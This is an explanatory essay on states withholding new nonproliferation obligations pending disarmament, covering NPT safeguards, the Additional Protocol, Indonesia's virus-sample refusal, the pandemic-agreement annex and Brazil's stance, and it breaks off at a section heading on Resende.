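# Withholding new nonproliferation obligations until disarmament progresses, and whether states would do the same over AI

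## The nuclear treaty's exchange and the obligations added to it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Of its 191 parties, five count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The others, the non-nuclear-weapon states, have renounced nuclear weapons and allow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect their civilian nuclear activities. Many of them see this as an exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a serious effort by the five to disarm.

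Since the 1990s, the nuclear-weapon states and many others have pressed for additional obligations, mainly wider inspections and tighter rules on nuclear exports. Some states, including Brazil and Egypt, have declined new obligations, citing the slow pace of disarmament as one reason, while continuing to honour their existing ones. This is withholding, and it matters to people who plan international rules for AI because such rules would place obligations on countries that do not build the most capable systems and might reasonably want something in return.

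### Who promised what

Four articles of the treaty contain most of the exchange. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes their text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

| Article | Who makes the promise | What they promise | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | On joining |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | To accept IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting) on all nuclear material in peaceful use | Talks with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force; an agreement in force within 18 months after that |
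| III | All parties | To export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | On joining |
| IV | All parties | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and help the "fullest possible exchange" of technology | No date |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament | "At an early date" for the arms race; no date for disarmament |

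Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so states that did so later cannot qualify. Article VI applies to all parties, but those with arsenals to negotiate away are mostly the five nuclear-weapon states.

The timetables are very unequal. An original party had about two years at most to bring its inspection agreement into force, though three non-nuclear-weapon parties still had no such agreement in force in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Article VI sets no deadline and creates no inspectorate. It is also a promise to negotiate, which is weaker than a promise to disarm. A nuclear-weapon state can point to the talks it has held, and a critic can reply that decades of talks without an end in sight are not good faith. The wording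 does not settle which of them is right.

Whether this is an exchange at all is debatable. No clause makes Articles II and III conditional on Article VI, so on the face of the text, inspections do not lapse if disarmament stalls. A party that wants to leave must cite "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests and give three months' notice.

Politically, though, the parties often talk as if they had struck a bargain. Every five years or so they hold a review conference, where they assess the treaty and try to agree on a document by consensus. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026) reproduces the final document of 2010, which places the renunciation of nuclear weapons in the context of "corresponding legally binding commitments" by the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. The passage is in a part issued on the conference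 president's own responsibility, so it is somewhat weaker evidence of what everyone accepted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, joined the complaining governments in this view in 2026, when she told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep up nonproliferation while they neglected disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

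### Comprehensive safeguards and what Iraq hid

Article III of the NPT left the details of inspection to an agreement between each state and the IAEA. A committee of IAEA members worked out the model for these agreements in 1970 and 1971. The NPT requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to have one, usually called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

The method is close to bookkeeping. Under the IAEA's model, a state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas" and records whatever enters each area, leaves it, or appears or disappears there through processing. It reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors audit the records, take measurements of their own, and use seals and cameras to keep watch on material between visits. For each area they then work out two sums:

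- Book inventory = last physical count + increases − decreases
- Material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical count

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a plant held 500 kg of uranium at the last count, then received 120 kg and shipped 100 kg. Its records should show 520 kg. If inspectors find 519.7 kg, they must judge whether measurement error explains the missing 0.3 kg. The declared aim of inspection is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the risk of detection is meant to deter states from trying.

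Safeguards seem to work for material that a state has declared. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, reports no significant diversions of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement, though it could only count diversions that someone had detected. The problem was whatever a state did not declare. The IAEA had the right and the duty to cover all nuclear material, declared or not, but in practice inspectors went to declared facilities, and within those only to agreed "strategic points". Uranium mines were outside the system, and so were factories that made enrichment equipment if they held no nuclear material. A state could build a new plant without telling the IAEA until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived.

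Inspectors could reach other places through a special inspection. But such inspections had come to look like accusations, and before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one, in Romania, at the government's own request.

Iraq used nearly every one of these gaps. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much greater powers there, and inspectors found a large secret weapons programme. At the Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings on the site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and tested uranium-enrichment equipment. Iraq had larger plants elsewhere. One used more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate that Iraq had produced itself and did not have to report, because it was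 not yet pure enough.

Much of this violated Iraq's agreement, but not all of it. Several big plants had not yet received nuclear material, so under the 180-day rule Iraq had no firm duty to report them. Better enforcement of the existing agreement would not have closed this gap.

In 1992 inspectors in North Korea took samples that contradicted the government's account of how often it had separated plutonium. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council. The IAEA did all this under an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, which could suggest that it needed better laboratories and more nerve rather than new legal powers. However, Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the suspect activities were all at or beside declared facilities, which probably made them easier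 to expose, and the United States had supplied satellite images. The IAEA could not count on either advantage against a programme scattered across a country, as Iraq's was.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA sorted possible remedies by whether its existing agreements already allowed them. Those that were allowed needed only a decision by the Board, the body of 35 states that makes IAEA policy. The Board approved earlier notice of new plants in 1992 and, in 1995, environmental sampling at places inspectors could already visit. The other remedies needed new consent from states. After negotiations from July 1996 to April 1997, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts an Additional Protocol adds it to its safeguards agreement, and 144 states had one in force by June 2025.

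Some of the later disputes appeared while the Protocol was being drafted. Developing countries feared that more spending on inspection would mean less technical assistance from the IAEA. States with large nuclear industries worried about cost and intrusion, and negotiators dropped proposals that would have made states report all imports of nuclear equipment, or trade in goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the Protocol could not have passed unless the nuclear-weapon states had offered to accept some of it. The United States accepted every measure, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states.

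The model text keeps this difference. According to its foreword, as printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept all the measures in the Protocol, while a nuclear-weapon state chooses the ones it considers useful.

The biggest change is in what a state has to declare. The list now includes:

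- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, wherever the state funds, authorises or controls it
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use and a map
- factories that make certain specialised items, such as parts for enrichment machines, and the scale of their output
- uranium mines, and larger holdings of uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment
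- exports of equipment specially designed for nuclear use
- approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, an item that the Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, also lists

Most of these answer to something that Iraq had been able to keep quiet about.

The Protocol also gives inspectors access to far more than the strategic points of the older agreement. They can go anywhere on the site of a declared facility, and they can ask to visit other places in the country when they need to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what the state has told them. The IAEA needs a reason for each visit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, it must also give at least 24 hours' notice for a location away from the declared sites and at least two hours' notice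 for certain inspections at declared facilities, or less in exceptional circumstances.

On such visits inspectors may take environmental samples. They wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses individual particles from the cloth. Traces of plutonium or enriched uranium can reveal work that went on nearby, even after the equipment is gone. The Protocol extends this technique to places other than nuclear facilities.

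Together these powers let the IAEA conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, which it otherwise could not do with much confidence. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, it can vouch that declared material stayed in peaceful use. Once a Protocol is in force and the IAEA has evaluated the state as a whole, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion". *Treaty Verification* (2025), a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes this as a finding that all nuclear material and facilities remained in peaceful use. Strictly, the IAEA finds no indication of undeclared material or activity, since nobody can prove that there is none.

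Export rules have tightened alongside inspection. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporting states agree on common conditions for nuclear sales, using a "trigger list" of items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. They set these conditions outside the NPT, without giving buyers a vote.

### The disarmament promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The states that resist new obligations mostly base their argument on three sets of promises made at NPT conferences. Many of these states act through the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states that submits common positions at NPT meetings. Egypt is a member and Brazil is an observer.

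Article X required the parties to decide after twenty-five years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. A fixed period would have given the non-nuclear-weapon states another date at which to question the progress made on disarmament, but they conceded an indefinite extension alongside the 1995 promises. The think tank BASIC (2026) describes the idea behind the deal as "permanence with accountability": the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up some leverage in exchange for a stronger review process.

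The non-nuclear-weapon states also got the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (1995). Its disarmament programme called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and systematic efforts by the nuclear-weapon states to cut their arsenals. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which Egypt has pressed for ever since. The principles also placed a demand on the non-nuclear-weapon states, saying that suppliers should insist on comprehensive safeguards before agreeing new nuclear sales. Suppliers as well as disarmament campaigners can therefore cite the document.

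In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states went further and gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their nuclear arsenals completely. The undertaking was one of thirteen practical steps in that year's final document, and it had no date either. By the next review conference, in 2005, the United States had moved away from its disarmament commitments. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, attributes a "credibility gap" between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states to this retreat. The 2005 conference produced no agreed outcome.

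The 2010 conference repaired some of the damage with a 64-point action plan on disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The review part of the same final document encouraged every party without an Additional Protocol to conclude one.

The review conferences held since then, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all failed to agree a substantive document, and the test-ban treaty has still not entered into force. During the 2026 negotiations, successive drafts lost the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. A state that believes it has received less than it was promised can cite all of this as evidence.

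### Refusing the new and breaching the old

None of these promises amended the NPT, and neither did the Additional Protocol. The treaty is very hard to amend because Article VIII requires approval by a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Amending a comprehensive safeguards agreement also requires the state's consent, along with the IAEA's.

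The Protocol therefore reaches a state only if that state accepts it. The 2010 final document calls this a "sovereign decision", and adds that the Protocol becomes a legal obligation once it is in force. (States still argue over how voluntary it ought to be.)

Refusing an inspection is a breach only if the state has agreed to allow it. In 1993 North Korea refused an inspection that its existing agreement allowed the IAEA to demand, and the Board found it in breach and reported the case to the Security Council. A state that has never accepted an Additional Protocol commits no breach by refusing a visit that only the Protocol would permit. Inspectors continue to count its declared material and check its seals, but it does not receive the IAEA's broader conclusion, and its neighbours and suppliers may judge the refusal for themselves.

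Supporters of the Protocol reasonably reply that every comprehensive safeguards agreement already covers all nuclear material, including any the state has hidden, and that the IAEA cannot properly verify all of it without the Protocol's tools. This is a strong argument for accepting the Protocol, but a government can decline it without breaking the agreement it signed.

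## How withholding an obligation works as a bargaining move

A government that may lawfully decline an Additional Protocol still needs a reason to do so. When it tells the nuclear-weapon states that it will accept more obligations once they disarm, it could mean at least three things:

- leverage: refusing will make the other side more likely to deliver
- reciprocity: it is unfair to give more while the other side gives nothing, whatever refusing achieves
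- cover: the real objection is cost or secrecy, and disarmament is a more respectable thing to cite

People who argue about withholding often mean different things by it. Some see it as leverage, which is a prediction that refusing new obligations will bring about disarmament, so evidence can count against it. Others see it as reciprocity, a moral claim that could be correct even if refusing never led to the removal of any warheads. The charge that withholding is cover usually comes from critics, but a government can use a complaint about unfairness as a pretext even when the unfairness is real.

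### Linking one issue to another

Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defines linkage as making a state's conduct on one issue depend on another state's behavior in a different area. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, write that most of the famous cases looked like attempts by countries to carry their bargaining or veto power from one area into others. President Nixon, for example, got Japan to restrain its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied.

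Tollison and Willett also saw a friendlier use for linkage, drawn from the economics of exchange. Two deals that would fail separately can succeed together. In an invented example, country A would gain 10 and country B would lose 4 from one deal, while A would lose 3 and B would gain 8 from another. B would block the first and A would block the second. If they vote on both at once, A gains 7 and B gains 4, so both agree.

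A state that withholds a new obligation is usually both seeking leverage and appealing to fairness. It has no say over other states' nuclear arsenals, but it can refuse inspections, so it tries to use its consent to influence what happens to those arsenals. It also describes trading inspections for disarmament as fair, which it might be.

Weak states have tried this before on a larger scale. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, traced issue linkage to changes in what states know and want, and he thought negotiators had packaged the issues too early in the UN talks on the law of the sea. In his view, the issues had little in common, and the package came from a negotiating strategy of the weak. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this passage to disagree with it. One part of the package would have shared the proceeds of deep-sea minerals with developing countries.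 The United States and other rich countries opposed that part, and according to Fidler (2010), in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, the parties eventually revised it to suit those rich countries.

Linkage also makes negotiations harder to run. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe it as a popular way to bring more countries into an agreement, but note that earlier work had warned of higher transaction costs.

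### A simple model of refusal

It helps to write down what a state gains and loses by refusing. The model needs five quantities:

- D, the value to the state of the concession it wants
- π, the amount that refusing adds to the chance of getting that concession
- c, the cost of the new obligation, including money, intrusion and exposed secrets
- s, the direct benefit of the obligation to the state, such as more trust from suppliers
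- p, the penalty for refusing, such as criticism or lost trade

Let q be the chance that the concession arrives even if the state accepts the obligation. Then the two choices are worth:

- Accept: qD + s − c
- Refuse: (q + π)D − p

Refusing is better when **πD + c > s + p**. The term qD appears on both sides and cancels out, so a government that expects disarmament soon should reason about leverage in the same way as one that has given up on it. Both should ask only whether their own refusal makes disarmament more likely.

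Now take D = 100, s = 3 and p = 4, again invented, so that s + p = 7.

| Situation | c | π | πD + c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest cost, refusal barely helps | 5 | 0.01 | 6 | Accept |
| Modest cost, refusal helps a little more | 5 | 0.03 | 8 | Refuse, for leverage |
| High cost, refusal achieves nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | Refuse, because of the cost |

With a cost of 5, the state switches from accepting to refusing once π, the amount by which its refusal raises the chance of disarmament, passes 0.02. Nobody can estimate one country's effect on nuclear disarmament to within two percentage points, so a government that wants to believe it has enough leverage to justify refusing can sincerely believe it.

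To account for reciprocity, we can add a term f to the left-hand side for the value a government places on not giving more while others give nothing. If f = 2, the state in the first row also refuses, because 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. That state may think refusing is right even if it expects its refusal to achieve almost nothing.

An observer could not tell the leverage state from the high-cost state from their speeches alone, because both would say they will accept the obligation when the nuclear-weapon states disarm. The high-cost state has good reason to say this, since other governments may sympathise with a complaint about disarmament and criticise it less, which lowers p. They would probably sympathise less with a wish to protect industrial secrets, one of the motives people attribute to Brazil.

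Conduct is more informative, provided that conditions change. If inspectors agreed to stay away from sensitive equipment, cutting the cost from 10 to 5, the high-cost state would accept, while the leverage state would have no reason to change its position. If the penalty for refusing rose by 2, the leverage state would accept (8 against 9) and the high-cost state would still refuse (10 against 9). If the concession actually arrived, the leverage state would accept because it had nothing left to bargain for, while the high-cost state would still refuse and have to give a different reason.

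A state can also have mixed motives. With c = 6.5 and π = 0.01, it refuses by 7.5 to 7. Neither the cost nor the leverage would be enough alone, so both are reasons for the refusal.

π may also not be positive. A nuclear-weapon state that worries about secret programmes elsewhere might be less willing to disarm if inspection is weak, so refusing would make the concession less likely. This is a serious objection to the leverage claim, but it doesn't affect the reciprocity claim.

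### When the other side would pay

So far π has been taken as given, but in practice it depends mostly on the party asking for the obligation. That party should make the concession only if the value of the obligation to it, V, is greater than what it would lose by conceding, K.

V is smaller than it might appear because it counts only what the obligation adds, and a government with spy satellites and intelligence agencies already knows something about other countries' nuclear activities. K may be larger than it appears because rewarding one state for withholding could encourage others to do the same. For a nuclear-weapon state, one more country's Additional Protocol is surely worth much less than its entire arsenal. If so, a single refusal adds almost nothing to the chance of complete disarmament.

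A state might therefore do better by asking for less. Raising the chance of a concession worth 100 by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1, whereas raising the chance of a concession worth 10 by 30 percentage points is worth 3. But a government that has presented its refusal as a matter of principle will find it difficult to announce that it would accept a tenth of what it demanded.

The asking party can also win over the leverage state in the table by raising s or p by slightly more than 1, for example with a reactor sale or a threat to cancel one, instead of making a concession worth 100. It will often find such sweeteners and threats more attractive than the concession the refusing state asked for.

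Refusing states also face a free-rider problem, because every country benefits from disarmament, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Suppose ten states are all in the position of the first row, and each refusal adds 0.01 to the chance of disarmament. Each accepts, because 6 is less than 7. If all ten refused, the chance would rise by 0.10. Leaving out qD, which is the same in every case, each would end up with 6 after the penalty (10 − 4), compared with −2 if all ten accepted (3 − 5). But a state that accepted while the other nine refused would get 7 (9 + 3 − 5), so each would prefer to leave the refusing to the others. A bloc with a common position may overcome this if its members keep to that position at home.

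### The problem of going first

A bargain that suits both sides may still require one of them to deliver first. Once it has, the other side has what it wanted and less reason to deliver in return. The first side can foresee this and may refuse a deal it would otherwise have liked. The NPT's unequal timetables are an acute case of this problem.

One remedy is to trade in small steps. Suppose each side is to hand over something that it values at 10 and the other values at 15. A side that hands over everything first and gets nothing back loses 10. If the two split the exchange into five equal rounds, it loses only 2, because it can stop after the first broken promise. This works less well towards the end, when the side that moves last has little future trade to lose. It also works only for things that can be divided. A government can dismantle warheads in batches, but letting inspectors look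 for hidden plants in only a fifth of the country would be of little use.

A state that performs first could also put an expiry date on its obligation, so that it regains its bargaining power on the known date when the obligation comes up for renewal. The NPT had something like this until its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. But a promise that may lapse is worth less to the other side, which would presumably offer less in return. Neighbours who rely on inspections would also have to worry about what happens when the inspections end.

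Finally, the parties can hold back everyone's obligations until all the terms are ready, by putting a condition on signature or entry into force. That way no party has to go first. But if one side stalls, none of the obligations are carried out, so the condition favours whichever side is more comfortable with the status quo.

### Indonesia's virus samples

In one public health case, withholding did win something. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories used them to track how the viruses were changing and to help companies develop vaccines. Indonesia then stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) dates the refusal to late 2006, while other accounts date it to 2007.

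An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that developing countries gave their viruses away for free and then could not afford the products. In the interview *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris confirms that the Australian vaccine was too expensive for Indonesia to use.

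*Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* (2010) describes how Indonesia's government wanted a legally binding agreement on benefits, and attention to patents, before it would resume sharing bird flu samples with WHO's network. Because bird flu had hit Indonesia hard, WHO could not properly follow the virus or keep diagnostic tests up to date without the country's samples.

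Unlike a state that refuses an Additional Protocol, Indonesia stopped doing something it had done before. It was unclear whether this also broke an obligation. The network rested on custom rather than a treaty, and the older International Health Regulations (WHO's binding rules on outbreaks) did not cover influenza. Revised regulations took effect in June 2007 and required states to give WHO "public health information" about possible emergencies. The United States argued that this included samples, and that states had to share them without preconditions. On the opposite reading, "information" means facts and does not include physical samples of a virus. An earlier draft had listed samples separately from information. Fidler thought that neither side had an interest in a definitive answer.

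Fidler was less sympathetic to Indonesia's argument that it had rights over the virus under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their own biological resources. He replied that the convention exists to protect things that people have conserved and cultivated, whereas Indonesia was trying to get rid of bird flu. Still, he thought that possession might matter more than treaty interpretation, because whoever needed the samples would have to bargain for them.

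The bargaining took more than four years:

- In February 2007 Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement, which did not end the dispute.
- In March the United States and Japan agreed to give $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, for vaccine production and a stockpile. This did not end it either.
- In May the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, passed a resolution after last-minute talks. It asked WHO to set up a vaccine stockpile and to work out fairer terms for sharing viruses and benefits.
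- In September Indonesia shared some samples from two fatal cases in Bali, without giving up its position.
- In 2009 the member states failed to agree on the terms. Developing countries wanted binding benefits in the contracts under which samples change hands, and developed countries did not.

The failure of the $18 million is roughly what one would expect from the model. Fidler describes the money as an effort independent of the talks, so Indonesia could apparently have it whether or not it sent any samples. The money therefore drops out of the comparison, as qD did.

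A different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009, and rich countries bought nearly all the vaccine companies could make. Some promised donations, but only after learning that one dose was enough for adults and that the virus was fairly mild. The United States pledged 10% of its purchases in September, then in October put the donation off until all at-risk Americans had access. Meanwhile, countries with H1N1 cases sent in their samples and asked for nothing in return. Fidler noted in May 2010 that Indonesia was still the only country to have refused to share samples, and that even governments that supported it kept sharing, as the ten states in the example above would be tempted to do.

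Fidler concluded that a global framework was unlikely because rich countries benefited from the existing arrangements. About a year later, in May 2011, the World Health Assembly unanimously adopted one, as WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* records.

### How much the refusal won

The negotiated text, WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2011), puts the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". It covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not seasonal flu. Countries should send samples quickly, and by doing so they consent to WHO passing them to companies under standard contracts.

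These contracts contain much of what Indonesia had asked for. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* (2023) explains that a vaccine maker typically promises WHO at least 10% of its production during a pandemic, or reserves at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay contributions before any pandemic. WHO spends most of this money on preparedness in countries with weak capacities, according to its Q&A page *Influenza*. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) reports that this money had supported work in 86 countries by April 2026.

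The framework only partly addresses the problem of going first. The contributions are a staged exchange of sorts, because money and samples both flow in ordinary years. The vaccine is promised for a future emergency, and no influenza pandemic has tested that promise since 2011. In 2009 the Australian government told a manufacturer to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. A contract between WHO and a company may offer little protection if the company's own government does the same.

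Indonesia's refusal was probably a cause of the framework. Experts had recognised the shortage of vaccine in poor countries before 2006 without much result, and the 2007 resolution was a direct response to the dispute. Peter Horby, another of the scientists in *One world, one health*, thinks the refusal had a positive effect because it forced people to consider fair sharing. Its effect on the final terms is harder to judge, because the 2009 pandemic came between the resolution and the framework and gave everyone a vivid example of unequal access. Whether the refusal or the pandemic mattered more cannot be determined from one case.

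Indonesia's success does not reveal its motives either. Feldbaum and Michaud (2010), in *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests*, see a material interest in vaccines and in the capacity to make them. They also think the health minister stood up to powerful foreigners partly to impress a domestic audience. The refusal could bring leverage abroad and popularity at home, and the minister's speeches would have served both purposes. Western governments feared setting a precedent by giving in to "viral blackmail", and that precedent is one of the hidden costs in K.

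Indonesia was in an unusually strong position. It controlled something that other countries needed urgently, and it asked for vaccine and money, much of which companies could supply. A state that declines an Additional Protocol withholds something other countries need less urgently and asks for a far larger concession. The Indonesian case supports the general claim that withholding can work, but it is little evidence that withholding could bring about nuclear disarmament.

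Indonesia's advantage may also have been temporary. Laboratories can now do a good deal with a virus's genetic sequence, which can be sent by email. *Navigating the policy landscape* (2026) points out that the framework's definition of covered materials leaves out sequence data, so companies that use only the data do not go through the same contracts. Withholding the sample achieves much less if a company can work from an already published sequence.

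### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

Governments are now attempting the same exchange for other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. But the member states had put off its most contentious part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The annex is meant to settle how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and what vaccines, tests and treatments they receive in return.

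Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is final, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). This is a strong form of the last remedy described above, because developing countries do not have to take on the agreement's other duties first and hope for a fair annex afterwards.

The negotiators were due to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2026 but could not finish it. In July they still disagreed about much the same issues as in 2009, with sequence data now prominent. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to sequences. Developing countries would then have no guarantee of receiving the vaccines that companies made from their data, because WHO can hardly enforce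 a contract against a company it can't identify.

At the next meeting, in September, delegations discussed basic questions such as which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, but they reached no consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations told the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries, that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

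Waiting may well suit some governments better than others. If countries keep sharing samples out of habit, as they did in 2009, rich countries will still get much of what they need without giving anything in return, and poor countries will still lack guaranteed vaccines. But rich countries want faster and more reliable sharing, and they can't get a binding promise of it without the annex. Countries also differ in how well they can hold out. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* (2025) observes that Brazil's ability to produce medicines gives it more leverage in negotiating benefits. A country without such an industry has less to rely on while it waits.

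The ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026, again without a finished annex. Negotiators claimed "significant progress" on access and benefits, including on how benefit-sharing would work within a legally binding system, according to an AFP report, Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). That is at least some movement towards what developing countries sought in 2009. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that member states now aim to finish by the May 2027 Assembly. They have scheduled three more sessions, in January, February and March.

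## Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol

Brazil has never accepted an Additional Protocol, although it has more for inspectors to look at than most countries without nuclear weapons. According to *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), its report to that year's review conference, Brazil has the world's sixth-largest uranium reserves and two nuclear power plants, with a third under construction. It also enriches uranium with technology it developed itself. Enrichment produces reactor fuel and, taken much further, material for bombs. Its navy is working towards a nuclear-powered submarine.

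Brazilian officials have given several reasons for not adopting an Additional Protocol. Disarmament is one of them, but officials have not always given it the same weight.

### The disarmament condition from 1998 to 2026

Brazil joined the NPT in September 1998, 28 years after the treaty took effect. Its Congress had approved accession that July, in Legislative Decree 65, on the understanding that effective measures would follow to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and eliminate nuclear weapons completely. The legislators therefore tied accession to Article VI, though they expected disarmament itself and the article only commits states to negotiate.

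The legislators' understanding concerned the treaty rather than later additions to it, and Brazil has never treated that understanding as a reason to stop complying with the treaty. The Presidência da República's *Decreto No 2.864, de 7 de dezembro de 1998* (1998) brought the treaty into Brazilian law. It cites the legislators' approval but does not repeat their understanding.

In September 2004 Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, co-signed a newspaper article called "Nonproliferation and disarmament go hand in hand". The copy on his ministry's website lists seven foreign ministers as authors, including Egypt's. Their countries formed the New Agenda Coalition, which campaigns for disarmament. The ministers described the NPT as a bargain, complained of very little progress since 2000, and called for the test-ban treaty to enter into force. They also insisted that nobody could comply with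 the NPT "à la carte". They did not mention the Additional Protocol or threaten to withhold anything. The article shows that Brazil saw the treaty as an exchange, but a government can believe that and still accept more inspections.

Brazil's government made the condition explicit in December 2008 in its first National Defence Strategy, a presidential decree covering the armed forces and the defence industry. Brazil would accept no additions to the NPT that widened the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had advanced towards their own disarmament.

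The condition requires the nuclear powers to have "advanced" toward disarmament, not to have completed it. But it sets no number or date, and Brazil decides whether it has been met. In 2015 Brazil acknowledged that arsenals had shrunk, then pointed out that more than 16,000 weapons remained and that transparent, verifiable and irreversible progress had been "elusive". A nuclear-weapon state that dismantled another thousand warheads could not know whether Brazil would consider the condition met, so the condition gives it little reason to dismantle them.

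The 2015 report contains two versions of the policy. In one passage, Brazil wrote that any new commitment must be "considered in the light of" how the whole treaty is working, particularly disarmament. That wording leaves room to accept a Protocol for other reasons. In a later passage, Brazil repeated the 2008 condition and said it would take on additional safeguards "only after" the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. It justified this condition by citing its "impeccable track record", apparently treating good conduct as grounds for an exemption.

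Later defence documents say less about the subject. The government is supposed to revise its defence policy and strategy every four years. A *Política Nacional de Defesa* that went to Congress, apparently the 2020 draft, supports the elimination of nuclear weapons by the countries that have them. Congress approved the 2020 drafts only in May 2024, according to Ferreira and Alves (2025), and by then the government was already rewriting them.

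That rewriting produced the Ministério da Defesa's *Política Nacional de Defesa e Estratégia Nacional de Defesa* (2025), which President Lula approved by decree in November 2025. The same decree revoked the one that had enacted the 2008 strategy. The section on nuclear technology no longer contains the disarmament condition. In 2008 the government claimed that no country was more active than Brazil in pursuing nuclear disarmament, while the new section contains a similar claim about nonproliferation.

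This may be a change of policy, or the defence ministry, which does not speak for Brazil at NPT meetings, may just have tidied its wording. Brazil's diplomats at those meetings still make the link to disarmament, but more loosely. On 5 May 2026, Brazil (2026) told the review conference's committee on nonproliferation that nonproliferation "cannot be meaningfully pursued in isolation" from the disarmament obligations of the nuclear-weapon states. It called Additional Protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and said nobody could make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. It did not say it would accept one after disarmament advanced, or at any other time.

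Four days earlier, in the disarmament debate, Brazil (2026) had complained of a "deficit of implementation" and aligned itself with the New Agenda Coalition's statement. It did not mention the Protocol there either, although that would have been a natural place to offer to accept it in return for progress on disarmament.

The 2026 wording is softer in one way, since a future government could accept a Protocol without waiting for the nuclear-weapon states to act. It also better suits a government that never wants one, because calling the Protocol voluntary, unlike promising to reconsider after disarmament, does not commit a state to reconsidering.

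### The centrifuges at Resende

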